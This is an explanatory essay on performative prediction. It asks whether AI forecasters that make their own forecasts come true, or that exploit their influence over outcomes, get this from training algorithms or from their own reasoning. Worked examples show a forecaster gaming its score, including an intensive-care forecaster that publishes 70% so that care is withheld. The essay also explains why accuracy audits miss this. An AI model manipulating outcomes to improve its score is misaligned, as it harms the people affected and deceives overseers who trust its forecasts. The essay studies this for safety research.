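# Whether self-fulfilling AI predictions come from the training algorithm or from the trained model's own reasoning

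## How a forecast can change the event it forecasts

A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the probability of the event it predicts. A newspaper that forecasts a bank run may prompt depositors to withdraw their money, and a well-known economist who forecasts a recession may persuade firms to put off building factories. This matters for AI because developers train many systems to predict, and grade them on how closely their predictions match what happens. A system can earn a better grade by foreseeing events more accurately or by publishing forecasts that make events easier to foresee. When a trained system publishes such forecasts, the cause may be the algorithm that trained it or the system's own reasoning about the effects of what it publishes.

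The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with an imaginary bank run. He had earlier described the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which leads people to act in ways that make it false. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) proposes a counterfactual test, under which a belief fulfils itself only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. For example, a teacher who correctly expects a pupil to do well may have spotted talent. The expectation helped to make itself true if the teacher would have taught the pupil worse with a lower expectation, and the pupil would have done worse as a result.

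*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the subject to machine learning. It opens with a lender whose model predicts that an applicant is likely to default. The lender therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that recommends the fastest road away from a concert, and so many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest.

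Sometimes a forecast changes only the record of the event. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) discusses police forces that send extra patrols to places where software predicts crime. The patrols record more crime there, even if the amount of crime stays the same. An AI forecaster is graded on the recorded outcome, so it hardly matters for its grade whether the forecast changed the event or only the record.

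### Outcome maps and fixed points

Let p be the published probability of some event, and let f(p) be the true probability of the event once p is public. The function f is the outcome map. If nobody reacts to the forecast, f is a flat line; if a higher forecast makes the event likelier, f slopes upwards. A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate after publication, so that f(p) = p, and "self-fulfilling prediction" is another name for it. (On a flat map the fixed point is merely a correct forecast, and it would fail Biggs's test. The name fits only where f varies.)

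*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that a continuous f always has at least one fixed point. If a change in the forecast always moves the true probability by less than some fixed fraction of that change, there is exactly one. Steeper functions can have several. The paper's example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with a smooth f whose fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Each of those three forecasts would be accurate if published, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one to publish.

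There may also be no forecast that is accurate once published. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, gives a stylised example in which officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. In the example, distancing always keeps cases low, and cases always soar without it. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so every possible forecast is wrong.

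### What a scoring rule rewards

A proper scoring rule is a way of grading forecasts under which honesty pays best, provided the forecast does not affect the event. The standard example is squared error, also known as the Brier score. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected loss of forecasting p is

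q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures how far the forecast p is from the event's true probability q. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is. It peaks at 0.25 for a fair coin flip and falls to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. If q is fixed, the forecaster can't change that uncertainty, and the best forecast is p = q.

The proviso carries a lot of weight. Boeken and colleagues trace it to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who assumed explicitly that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Drop the assumption, put f(p) in place of q, and the expected loss becomes

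(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

Now p appears in both terms. A forecaster can reduce its loss by moving its forecast closer to the true probability, or by moving the true probability towards 0 or 1, where the outcome is less uncertain. Hudson (2025) observes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that strictly proper rules in general, not just squared error, give higher expected scores when the outcomes are more extreme.

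Performative exploitation means improving a forecast's score by changing the event instead of predicting it better. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes both options for a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can learn what its users like, or it can drive away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in a system's data caused by the system's own outputs.

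### Two invented banks

Two constructed examples make the arithmetic concrete. Both banks are invented, and the numbers are chosen for convenience.

**Example 1.** A bank fails with probability 0.30 if the forecast stays sealed in an envelope. If the forecast is public, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p: a gloomy forecast frightens depositors and a cheerful one calms them. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives a single fixed point at 0.40, where the expected loss is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. To find the loss of every other forecast, multiply out the general formula, which reduces to p² + f(p)(1 − 2p). Substituting the map gives

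p² + (0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − 2p) = 0.20 + 0.1p.

The squared terms cancel, so the expected loss is a straight line that rises with p. A forecaster therefore scores best by publishing 0, even though the true chance of failure is then 0.20. Being wrong adds 0.04 to its expected loss, but the lower uncertainty about the bank's fate reduces that loss by 0.08. Its expected loss of 0.20 is also lower than that of an honest forecaster whose forecast is kept secret, which is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21.

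**Example 2.** Here f(p) is 0.5 for forecasts below 0.7 and 0.95 for forecasts of 0.7 or higher, as might happen if newspapers picked up the story at 0.7. Both 0.5 and 0.95 are fixed points. The forecaster's expected loss is 0.25 at the first and 0.0475 at the second, so the forecast that makes the bank very likely to fail has less than a fifth of the expected loss of the one that leaves it an even chance.

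| Example | Published forecast | True chance of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.40 (fixed point) | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.50 (fixed point) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.95 (fixed point) | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Perdomo and colleagues define two terms for models that can also be used to compare such forecasts. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it scores best when every model is scored on the data its own deployment would produce. For a single probability under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. In Example 1, the forecast 0.40 is stable and 0 is optimal, while in Example 2, 0.95 is both.

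The stable and optimal models also differ in a biased coin flip that Perdomo and colleagues work through. A feature X equals +1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures the forecast's influence. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is +1, the stable model forecasts heads at 0.75, which matches the true probability. The optimal model forecasts about 0.83, when the true probability is about 0.77. This exaggeration reduces its expected error because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

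*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) identifies 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934 from a language-model search of historical newspapers. Sound banks did suffer runs, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but they seldom failed as a result. Among the financially weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, while those in the strongest tenth seldom did. The closest cases to a baseless published forecast are the 53 runs that began in misinformation or confusion, of which 11% ended in failure. So f should be close to flat for a healthy bank, and the jump to 0.95 in Example 2 is steeper than anything in these figures. However, the map from forecast to outcome may well be steeper for runs than for failures, and Oesterheld and colleagues' newspaper forecasts a run.

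### Self-fulfilment, exploitation and harm

A self-fulfilling forecast need not be manipulative. In Example 1, the forecast of 0.40 is self-fulfilling and accurate, but a forecaster that publishes it gives up score, because any lower number would have scored better. The forecast of 0.5 in Example 2 is also self-fulfilling, and a forecaster trying to exploit its influence would avoid it.

Exploitation need not be self-fulfilling. The forecast of 0 in Example 1 is false after publication, but it still scores best. Hudson describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, that care cuts the chance of death from 90% to 20%. No forecast for these patients is accurate, because any forecast above 70% triggers the care and lowers the chance to 20%, while any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The forecast that scores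 best is exactly 70%, the highest that does not trigger the care, so nine in ten of these patients die. Under squared error, its expected loss is 0.13, compared with more than 0.41 for any forecast just above 70%.

Either kind of forecast can be harmless or harmful. The exploitative forecast in Example 1 lowers the bank's chance of failure from 0.30 to 0.20, which helps depositors but misleads anyone who takes the forecast of 0 literally. The exploitative forecast in Example 2 makes the failure nearly certain. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a harmful example of a self-fulfilling forecast, in which a prognosis of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. King and Mertens describe a beneficial one, the Oak School experiment of 1968. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked about a fifth of the pupils at random and told their teachers that these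 children would soon show remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, the chosen children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than their classmates' scores.

King and Mertens also worry that a forecast that makes itself true hides the mistakes behind it, whether or not it does harm. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would catch the forecaster in Example 1, because a fifth of the banks it declared safe would fail, but would find nothing wrong with a forecaster that publishes 0.95 in Example 2. An auditor therefore cannot tell from accuracy records alone whether a predictor exploits its influence, or why it does so.

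### Where the behaviour could come from

Repeated retraining is one possible explanation for self-fulfilling forecasts. An organisation publishes a model's forecasts, collects the outcomes, fits a new model to them and publishes again. Each fit ignores the previous model's influence on the outcomes, and under suitable conditions the forecasts settle at a fixed point. The process does not steer them towards a low loss. In Example 1, retraining that began at 0.30 would move the forecast up to 0.40 and raise the expected loss from 0.23 to 0.24. So retraining can readily explain self-fulfilling forecasts, but it is a poor explanation for forecasts that achieve a lower loss by being wrong.

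A training method may also reward influence directly. Suppose a system publishes a forecast, the outcome is observed, and the update makes the system more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This partly rewards the forecast's effect on the outcome, and in Example 1 it would push p down the line 0.20 + 0.1p towards 0. Many training methods instead use a stop-gradient, which treats the outcome as given when the model is updated. The update then doesn't reward the forecast's effect on the outcome, even if that effect improved the score.

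Selection among training runs can reward forecasts for influencing events, even though every update within a run may ignore that influence. Developers often run an outer loop, a process that compares whole training runs and keeps, copies or adjusts the better ones. In population-based training, the version that Krueger and colleagues studied, many models train at once, and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. A model whose forecasts happened to make the world more predictable will score better and be copied more often. A commenter on the forum post *Predictors as Agents* wrote that an algorithm that tries many random settings and keeps the best performer would favour self-fulfilling forecasts, whereas gradient descent, which improves predictions by small local steps, would not necessarily do so.

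The last candidate is the trained model itself. An influence-pursuing model represents how its outputs affect events and selects outputs for those effects. For the bank in Example 2, it would calculate that publishing 0.95 leads to a more predictable world than publishing 0.5, and so it would publish 0.95. It could do the same for a bank or an election that never appeared in its training.

Hudson gives a different list, in answer to a narrower question: how influence-seeking forecasts could arise if nobody deliberately trains on a forecast's impact. Hudson names four pathways:

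- a model that searches over possible forecasts, by design or because it learned to, and picks the one with the best expected score;
- selection pressures other than gradient descent, such as population-based training or economic competition;
- generalisation from purely historical training data to a setting where the model can influence the outcome;
- the development of powerful models by some process that does not rely on gradients.

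An influence-pursuing model searches over forecasts, and selection pressure is the outer loop, with the market added as a second one. Direct reward is missing because Hudson's question excludes it. Plain retraining is also missing, which is reasonable because it can reach a fixed point without anything optimising for influence. The generalisation pathway is harder to place because it describes how a model might come to use its influence even though no training signal ever rewarded it. That makes it more a possible origin of the influence-pursuing model than an alternative to it. The pathway through methods without gradients is a placeholder, since what it would produce depends on the method.

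### Two meanings of "comes from"

That overlap points to an ambiguity in the question. Saying that a behaviour comes from the training algorithm may mean that training first produced it, or that training is still producing it. One of these can be true of a model while the other is false.

Suppose a forecaster went through population-based training on banks like the one in Example 1 and now always publishes 0. The outer loop first produced this behaviour, but now that training is over, something in the model must be producing it. That could be as simple as a stored number, or it could be a calculation about how depositors will react. The two would lead to the same forecasts until depositors began to react differently. If people started to read a forecast of 0 as a sign of a cover-up and rushed to withdraw, the model with the stored number would keep publishing 0, while the model that calculates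 would switch to whatever forecast now worked.

Krueger and colleagues define three terms that help explain how a learner came to behave as it does, but not how it reasons now. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* to a learner if the learner would, given enough capacity and training, pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. In Example 1, an incentive to publish 0 is present as soon as forecasts are public, and the choice of training algorithm decides whether it is revealed. But "pursued" describes only conduct, so publishing 0 counts as pursuit whether it comes from a stored habit or a deliberate calculation. Finding that a learner pursues the incentive therefore does not show how it reasons.

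If the training process is at fault, developers can change what the updates give credit for or how they compare runs. A model that already pursues influence is harder to fix, because repairing the training process does not by itself repair the model, and the model may keep pursuing influence in settings its developers never tested. Hudson's toy experiments offer slight evidence of this, since removing the incentive alone undid learned manipulation more slowly and less completely than training in zero-sum competition did.

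Careful training may not prevent self-fulfilling predictions. In a forum discussion, *Can’t we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?*, one participant argues that developers can avoid the problem by never letting a model's outputs influence the outcomes it trains on. Another replies that a sufficiently capable model could deduce that self-fulfilling prophecies exist without having met one. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it chooses its forecast without considering the forecast's effects, and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. In a purely historical data set, no forecast by the model ever affected an outcome, so both kinds of predictor can fit the data equally well. They behave differently only once people start to read the forecasts.

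## Repeated retraining and the forecasts it settles on

Developers often retrain a model on newer data when they notice that it has become less accurate, and they can do this without knowing why the data changed. If the model's own forecasts caused part of the change, each round of retraining fits the model to data that its previous version influenced. This loop can settle on self-fulfilling forecasts even if nothing in the model represents its influence on the data.

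### Two retraining procedures

Perdomo and colleagues analyse two versions of the loop. Write θ for a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. In repeated risk minimisation, the developers

1. deploy the current model, θₜ;
2. collect data from D(θₜ);
3. find the model with the lowest expected loss on those data, and deploy it as θₜ₊₁.

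Repeated gradient descent changes only the last step. The developers move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the data they just collected, then deploy the model again.

For the invented banks, a model is a single number p. If a fraction f(p) of banks fail after the forecast p, then f(p) is the number with the lowest squared error on those data. Repeated risk minimisation therefore follows the rule pₜ₊₁ = f(pₜ), where each new forecast is the failure rate that followed the previous one, assuming each round has enough identical banks to measure that rate exactly. Repeated gradient descent moves p only part of the way towards f(p) in each round.

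In Example 1, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Suppose the first forecast is 0.9. Then 65% of banks fail, so the retrained model forecasts 0.65. The lower forecast frightens fewer depositors, and the failure rate drops to 52.5%. Each round of retraining halves the distance to the fixed point at 0.40.

| Round | Forecast, starting at 0.9 | Expected loss | Forecast, starting at 0 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
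| 0 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.265 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.2525 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.4625 | 0.2463 | 0.35 | 0.235 |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The sequence that starts at 0 shows more clearly that retraining does not select forecasts for their influence on outcomes. No forecast has a lower expected loss than 0, so a process that did so would have stayed there. Retraining moves away from 0 immediately, because a fifth of the banks fail and 0.2 fits that record better. The expected loss then rises in every round.

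### Stable and optimal models

The formal definitions separate the model that produces the data from the model that is scored on them. Let L(θ, φ) be the expected loss of model φ on data from D(θ), the data that appear when θ is deployed. Then

- θ is performatively stable if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ, φ) for every model φ;
- θ is performatively optimal if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(φ, φ) for every model φ.

The first condition compares models on fixed data, while the second evaluates each alternative model on the data it would itself produce. Repeated risk minimisation picks the φ that minimises L(θₜ, φ), so it can converge only to a stable model.

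As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, this also makes stability much easier to check than optimality. Developers can deploy one model, retrain on the resulting data and see whether the model changes. To show that a model is optimal, they would need to know what data every other model would have produced.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimisation converges if the world reacts weakly enough to the model, specifically if ε < γ/β.

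- **ε, the sensitivity**, limits how far the data shift when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) may be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The measure for the data is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other.
- **γ, the strong convexity of the loss**, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.
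- **β, the smoothness of the loss**, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

Suppose two models differ by a distance d. The data they produce when deployed differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. The loss has a curvature of at least γ, so the models that best fit the two sets of data differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two models closer together, and the process converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

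For a single probability under squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. In Example 1, ε is 0.5, the slope of the outcome map, so each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 0.40.

Retraining may never settle if the condition fails. For example, if a bank's depositors and regulators overreact to forecasts so that f(p) = 1 − p, then ε is exactly 1. A forecast of 0.9 leads to a failure rate of 0.1, so the retrained model forecasts 0.1, which leads to a failure rate of 0.9, and the cycle repeats. A forecast of 0.5 would be accurate, but repeated risk minimisation reaches it only if it starts there, whereas small gradient steps do reach it.

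If the loss has no curvature, retraining may never settle, even when the data react only weakly to the model's predictions. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the loss is linear in the parameter, so the best fit always lies at one end of the permitted range. Retraining then moves the parameter back and forth between −1 and 1, however small the sensitivity ε is.

The theorem for repeated gradient descent has a stricter condition, which approaches ε < γ/(β + γ) as the steps become very small. Perdomo and colleagues leave open whether the condition is stricter because the procedures really differ or only because of their method of proof. In Example 1, ε equals γ/(β + γ), so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, but gradient steps still take the forecast to 0.40.

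Their simulation also converged in some settings outside the guaranteed range. It used the credit records of 18,357 people, who could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer to a lender's model. Both procedures converged when people reacted weakly but not when they reacted strongly, and none of the settings met the theorem's condition for gradient descent. The simulated borrowers changed only their features and never their chance of default, so the experiment tests whether retraining converges but has little bearing on self-fulfilling forecasts.

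### How far a stable model can be from an optimal one

Perdomo and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between stable and optimal models. If the loss changes by at most L times the change in a data point, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. This keeps them close when ε is small, but in Example 1, where L is 1, the bound is 0.5, half the probability scale, and the forecasts, 0.40 and 0, are 0.40 apart.

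A small gap in parameters may also come with a large difference in loss. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, study a model that predicts a quantity with a single number θ, where the quantity has mean μ₀ + μθ and standard deviation σ₀ + σθ. If the model affects only the mean, the stable and optimal predictions coincide. If it also affects the spread, the stable prediction's loss is higher than the optimal one's by a fraction σ²/(1 − μ)². With μ and σ both at 0.5, retraining settles on a prediction with twice the lowest possible loss, because it fits the mean of the current data without accounting for how a different prediction would have reduced the spread.

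Kabra and Patel show that a penalty on the size of θ can make retraining converge to the optimal prediction. The right penalty depends on μ and σ, which describe how the data respond to the model. Each update still treats the data as given, and the information about the model's influence enters through the developers' choice of penalty. A model can therefore reach the optimal prediction without having reasoned its way to it.

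### Why the update ignores influence

Suppose a model publishes p and the outcome turns out to be y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The squared error is (p − y)². An ordinary gradient update asks how this error would change if p changed while y stayed the same. The answer is the slope 2(p − y), and since y equals 1 with probability f(p), the average slope is

2(p − f(p)).

This is zero exactly when p = f(p). It is positive when the forecast is too high and negative when it is too low, so the update always moves the forecast towards the current failure rate.

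An update that counted influence would start from the expected loss, (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), and let f(p) vary along with p. Writing f′(p) for the slope of the outcome map, the result is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The extra term f′(p)(1 − 2p) accounts for all of the reward for influencing the outcome. At the fixed point of Example 1, where p = 0.40, it equals 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so a method that included it would push the forecast below 0.40. The ordinary update is zero there, so the forecast stays at 0.40.

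Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe the ordinary update as gradient descent with a stop-gradient in front of f(p). The name comes from a command in machine-learning software that uses a quantity's value but treats its slope as zero. Developers get the same effect without the command whenever they take the slope of the loss on an outcome that has already happened, because a recorded outcome is just a number. Taking the slope for each outcome and then averaging leaves out the forecast's influence on the outcome, but averaging the loss over outcomes before taking the slope includes it. Some reinforcement-learning methods average first, and an outer loop can reward influence even if every update inside it has a stop-gradient.

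Oesterheld and colleagues extend the calculation beyond squared error. For a differentiable proper scoring rule, the stop-gradient update is the gap f(p) − p multiplied by a factor that depends on the scoring rule and the forecast, so the update does not depend on the slope of f.

Treutlein and Hudson then prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. If p is a fixed point, forecasting p gives the event probability p. A strictly proper rule makes p the only best forecast in that case, so retraining keeps it. Conversely, if p is stable, it must be the best forecast of an event with probability f(p). The only best forecast of that event is f(p), so p = f(p).

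A similar result holds for prediction markets, where traders bet on an event and the market publishes a weighted average of their forecasts. A trader with a small weight can barely move the average and so gains mostly from being accurate. Treutlein and Hudson show that when every trader has a small weight, the market's equilibrium forecast lies close to a fixed point.

The retraining procedure behind these results could also run inside a trained model. Treutlein and Hudson describe an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, which learned from historical data to match its forecasts to its beliefs. When asked about an event it can influence, it might form a forecast, update its belief about what that forecast would cause, and revise the forecast until the two agree. This is the same loop as the bank's retraining, with the same fixed points. If we find a model at a fixed point, we therefore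 cannot tell from that alone whether the developers' retraining or the model's own computation took it there.

Treutlein and Hudson prefer oracles with a stop-gradient to those without one, because oracles with a stop-gradient report what they believe and do not choose among fixed points to serve a goal. They still think the safest oracles are those that forecast only what they cannot influence, since the search for a fixed point may itself lead to a harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a model trained with the right incentives may still pursue a different objective on new questions.

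### Which fixed point retraining reaches

In Example 2, f(p) is 0.5 when p is below 0.7 and 0.95 when p is 0.7 or higher. If the first forecast is 0.69, half the banks fail, and every later forecast is 0.5. If the first forecast is 0.70, 95% of the banks fail, and every later forecast is 0.95. The expected loss is much lower at 0.95 than at 0.5, but this difference doesn't affect any update. With exact frequencies, the first forecast alone determines whether retraining settles at 0.5 or 0.95.

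Because this map jumps at 0.7, no finite ε describes it, and Perdomo and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. Retraining still converges in a single round, but it can settle on more than one forecast.

Retraining fails to reach some fixed points from almost every starting forecast. In Oesterheld and colleagues' newspaper example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate. If the outcome map crosses the line f(p) = p at each of these points, it lies below the line between 0.1 and 0.6 and above it between 0.6 and 0.9. Small gradient steps therefore lead from 0.59 down to 0.1 and from 0.61 up to 0.9. The forecast of 0.6 is as accurate as the other two, but retraining moves away from it after the slightest error.

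Random variation in small training samples can move the forecast from one fixed point to another. Suppose developers in Example 2 retrain each time on only ten banks. At the forecast of 0.5, there is a 17% chance in each round that seven or more of the ten fail by luck, which takes the next forecast to 0.7 or higher. At 0.95, the chance that six or fewer fail is about one in a thousand. The forecast would therefore spend more than 99% of its time in the upper region, where outcomes are more predictable, even though no update takes account of the forecast's influence on outcomes. With a thousand banks per round, such jumps would almost never happen. So if a retrained model ends up at the more predictable fixed point, the size of its training samples needs checking before anyone infers that something was optimising for predictability.

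Kabra and Patel find a milder effect of small samples when there is just one fixed point. If the model shifts only the mean of the data and developers collect the same amount of data each time, the parameters keep scattering around the stable point and never converge exactly. The scatter shrinks only if developers collect larger samples or make smaller updates over time.

### A retracted argument about generative models

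*Predictors as Agents* originally argued for a stronger conclusion, that pure prediction training would steer a model towards the self-confirming forecast whose outcome is easiest to predict. Its example is a model that predicts the video feed from a camera in an AI laboratory whose staff consult its predictions. Bob, a staff member, suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he spreads rumours about her and she then denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she then supports him. Either prediction would come true, and in the original argument the model was expected to make the one that scored better.

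The author later concluded that this was wrong. Suppose a generative model, which samples its predictions from a learned distribution, produces prediction A 70% of the time and prediction B 30% of the time, and each comes true whenever the model makes it. The new training data then contain A and B in the same proportions, so training doesn't push the model to change the split. If B is easier to predict in detail, the model will learn the details of B sooner, but it won't produce B more often.

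Suppose A makes up a share a of the data and a generative model assigns it probability r. Under the standard loss for such models, the expected loss is −a log r − (1 − a) log(1 − r), which is lowest at r = a. Every split is therefore stable under repeated retraining, including 70/30, 30/70 and all A.

Small disturbances to the split can add up because nothing corrects them. If each round of training copies the shares from a finite sample, the split drifts at random until one prediction has a 100% share. The probability that this prediction is A is 70%, A's starting share. The author also expected that a model that learns simple patterns more readily would give more weight to simpler fixed points. Simple patterns are often predictable, so the result might resemble the original post's forecast. But the cause would be different, because a learning bias would favour simple patterns whether or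 not they improved the model's score.

### When no single forecast is accurate

In Hudson's intensive-care example, a forecast risk of death above 70% triggers extra care that cuts a patient's chance of death from 90% to 20%. Repeated risk minimisation never settles on a forecast in this case. After a forecast of 90%, patients receive the care and 20% die. The retrained model then forecasts 20%, so patients go without the care and 90% die, and retraining again returns the forecast to 90%.

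Training by gradient descent, Hudson notes, would fluctuate around the threshold. Below 70%, each small step pulls the forecast up towards the observed 90%; above 70%, it pulls the forecast down towards 20%. Near the threshold the downward pull is stronger, because 70 is further from 20 than from 90. The two balance when the forecast is above the threshold in two rounds out of seven, which gives an overall death rate of

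(5/7 × 0.9) + (2/7 × 0.2) = 0.70.

The forecasts fluctuate around 70%, and over many rounds 70% of the patients die. The model seems very accurate to an auditor who looks only at averages.

Retraining therefore keeps the forecast close to 70%, which is also what an exploiting model would publish, but the death rates differ. An exploiting model never triggers the care, and 90% of its patients die, compared with 70% under gradient retraining, 55% under repeated risk minimisation, and 20% if every patient received the care.

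### Perfect calibration without information

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that this kind of average accuracy is always attainable. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that accurate forecasts exist under suitable conditions, but gave no efficient way to find them.

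Perdomo's method runs an algorithm that corrects its forecasts after every outcome, stores each version of the predictor, and then picks a stored version at random for every new case. The resulting forecasts are nearly "multicalibrated", meaning they match the outcomes on average across many chosen groups and levels of forecast. The method works even if the outcome map has jumps of any size, so it also covers thresholds like the one in the intensive-care unit. With yes-or-no outcomes and a suitable choice of groups, the predictor is also performatively stable.

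A well-calibrated predictor may still be useless. Perdomo constructs an event whose probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast matches the probability it produces. A predictor that randomly alternates between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Its squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 for a fair coin toss. A forecast of 0 would have lowered the event's probability to 0.01 and the squared error to 0.01.

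Ordinary retraining is enough to produce the bad outcome. Starting from a forecast of 0, repeated risk minimisation moves to 0.01, then 0.02, and reaches 0.5 after fifty rounds, with the expected loss rising throughout. Each correction is sensible given the latest data, but together they raise the event's probability from almost zero to one half. Exploitation would instead push the forecast towards 0 or 1, so a predictor making the world less predictable is poor evidence that the model is pursuing its own score.

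### Neural networks and deployed models

The convergence theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, a condition neural networks rarely meet. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two ways around this in their 2026 survey. Mofakhami and colleagues restated the conditions in terms of a network's outputs, so that the loss needs to be convex only in the predictions, as squared error is, and the data must not shift too much when the predictions change. Under these conditions, repeated risk minimisation converges for neural networks. Li and Wai allowed non-convex losses and proved convergence to models at which the stop-gradient update is close to zero. Training barely changes such a model, but a better model for the same data may exist.

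There is less evidence from real deployments. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, most experiments in the field take an existing data set and add an invented rule for how people react, partly because real populations can take years to respond to a model. These experiments can confirm that an algorithm behaves as its theorem predicts, but they can't show how steep the outcome map is for an actual bank or hospital.

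The loop is easiest to see in medicine. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) warns that models that predict patients' outcomes can change how those patients are treated, which alters the relationship between their measurements and their outcomes. Developers often overlook the effect of treatment when they build and validate such models. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a study from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, in which retraining could improve a model at first and then make it worse, because successful treatment had disrupted the link between how patients presented and their outcomes.

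Acting on one model's forecasts can also make other models less accurate. If doctors use a model's warnings to prevent sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they also prevent some of the deaths it would have caused. A new model that learns to predict death from those patients' records may underrate the danger of the same warning signs, even though it has never published a forecast.

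## Training methods that reward influence directly

Ordinary retraining settles at 0.40 in Example 1 because its update leaves out the term f′(p)(1 − 2p), the reward for changing what happens to the bank. Other training methods include that term, so they can move the forecast away from 0.40 even with the same squared error and the same banks. They don't need an outer loop to compare training runs, and the model doesn't have to work out how depositors will react.

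### The full derivative

The expected loss in Example 1 is 0.20 + 0.1p, so its full derivative is +0.1 at every forecast p. This derivative is the sum of two terms. The ordinary update uses only the first, 2(p − f(p)), which here equals p − 0.4. The second is the influence term, 0.5(1 − 2p), or 0.5 − p.

| Forecast | Ordinary slope | Influence term | Full derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.1 |
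| 0.40 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.20 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If training starts at 0.9, both slopes are positive, so both methods lower the forecast at first. The ordinary update stops at 0.40, while descent on the full derivative continues to 0, the lowest possible forecast. The direction of the early updates alone therefore doesn't reveal which method the developers were using.

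In Example 2 the outcome map is flat on both sides of its jump at 0.7, so the influence term is zero almost everywhere. A forecaster that starts at 0.5 and follows the full derivative therefore stays there, although 0.95 would score much better. A training method has to try forecasts above 0.7 to find the better score.

### Learning from scores alone

In reinforcement learning, the model produces varied forecasts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. Developers can use this method without knowing the outcome map. Suppose a forecaster in Example 1 publishes 0 for some banks and 0.40 for others, at random. Its average loss is 0.20 on the first group and 0.24 on the second. A policy-gradient method raises the probability of outputs that score better than average, so the forecaster publishes 0 more and more often. The update uses only the forecasts and their scores, but each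 score depends on an outcome that the forecast had already influenced.

An ordinary gradient update on the same records would instead raise the forecast of 0 towards 0.2 and leave the forecast of 0.40 alone.

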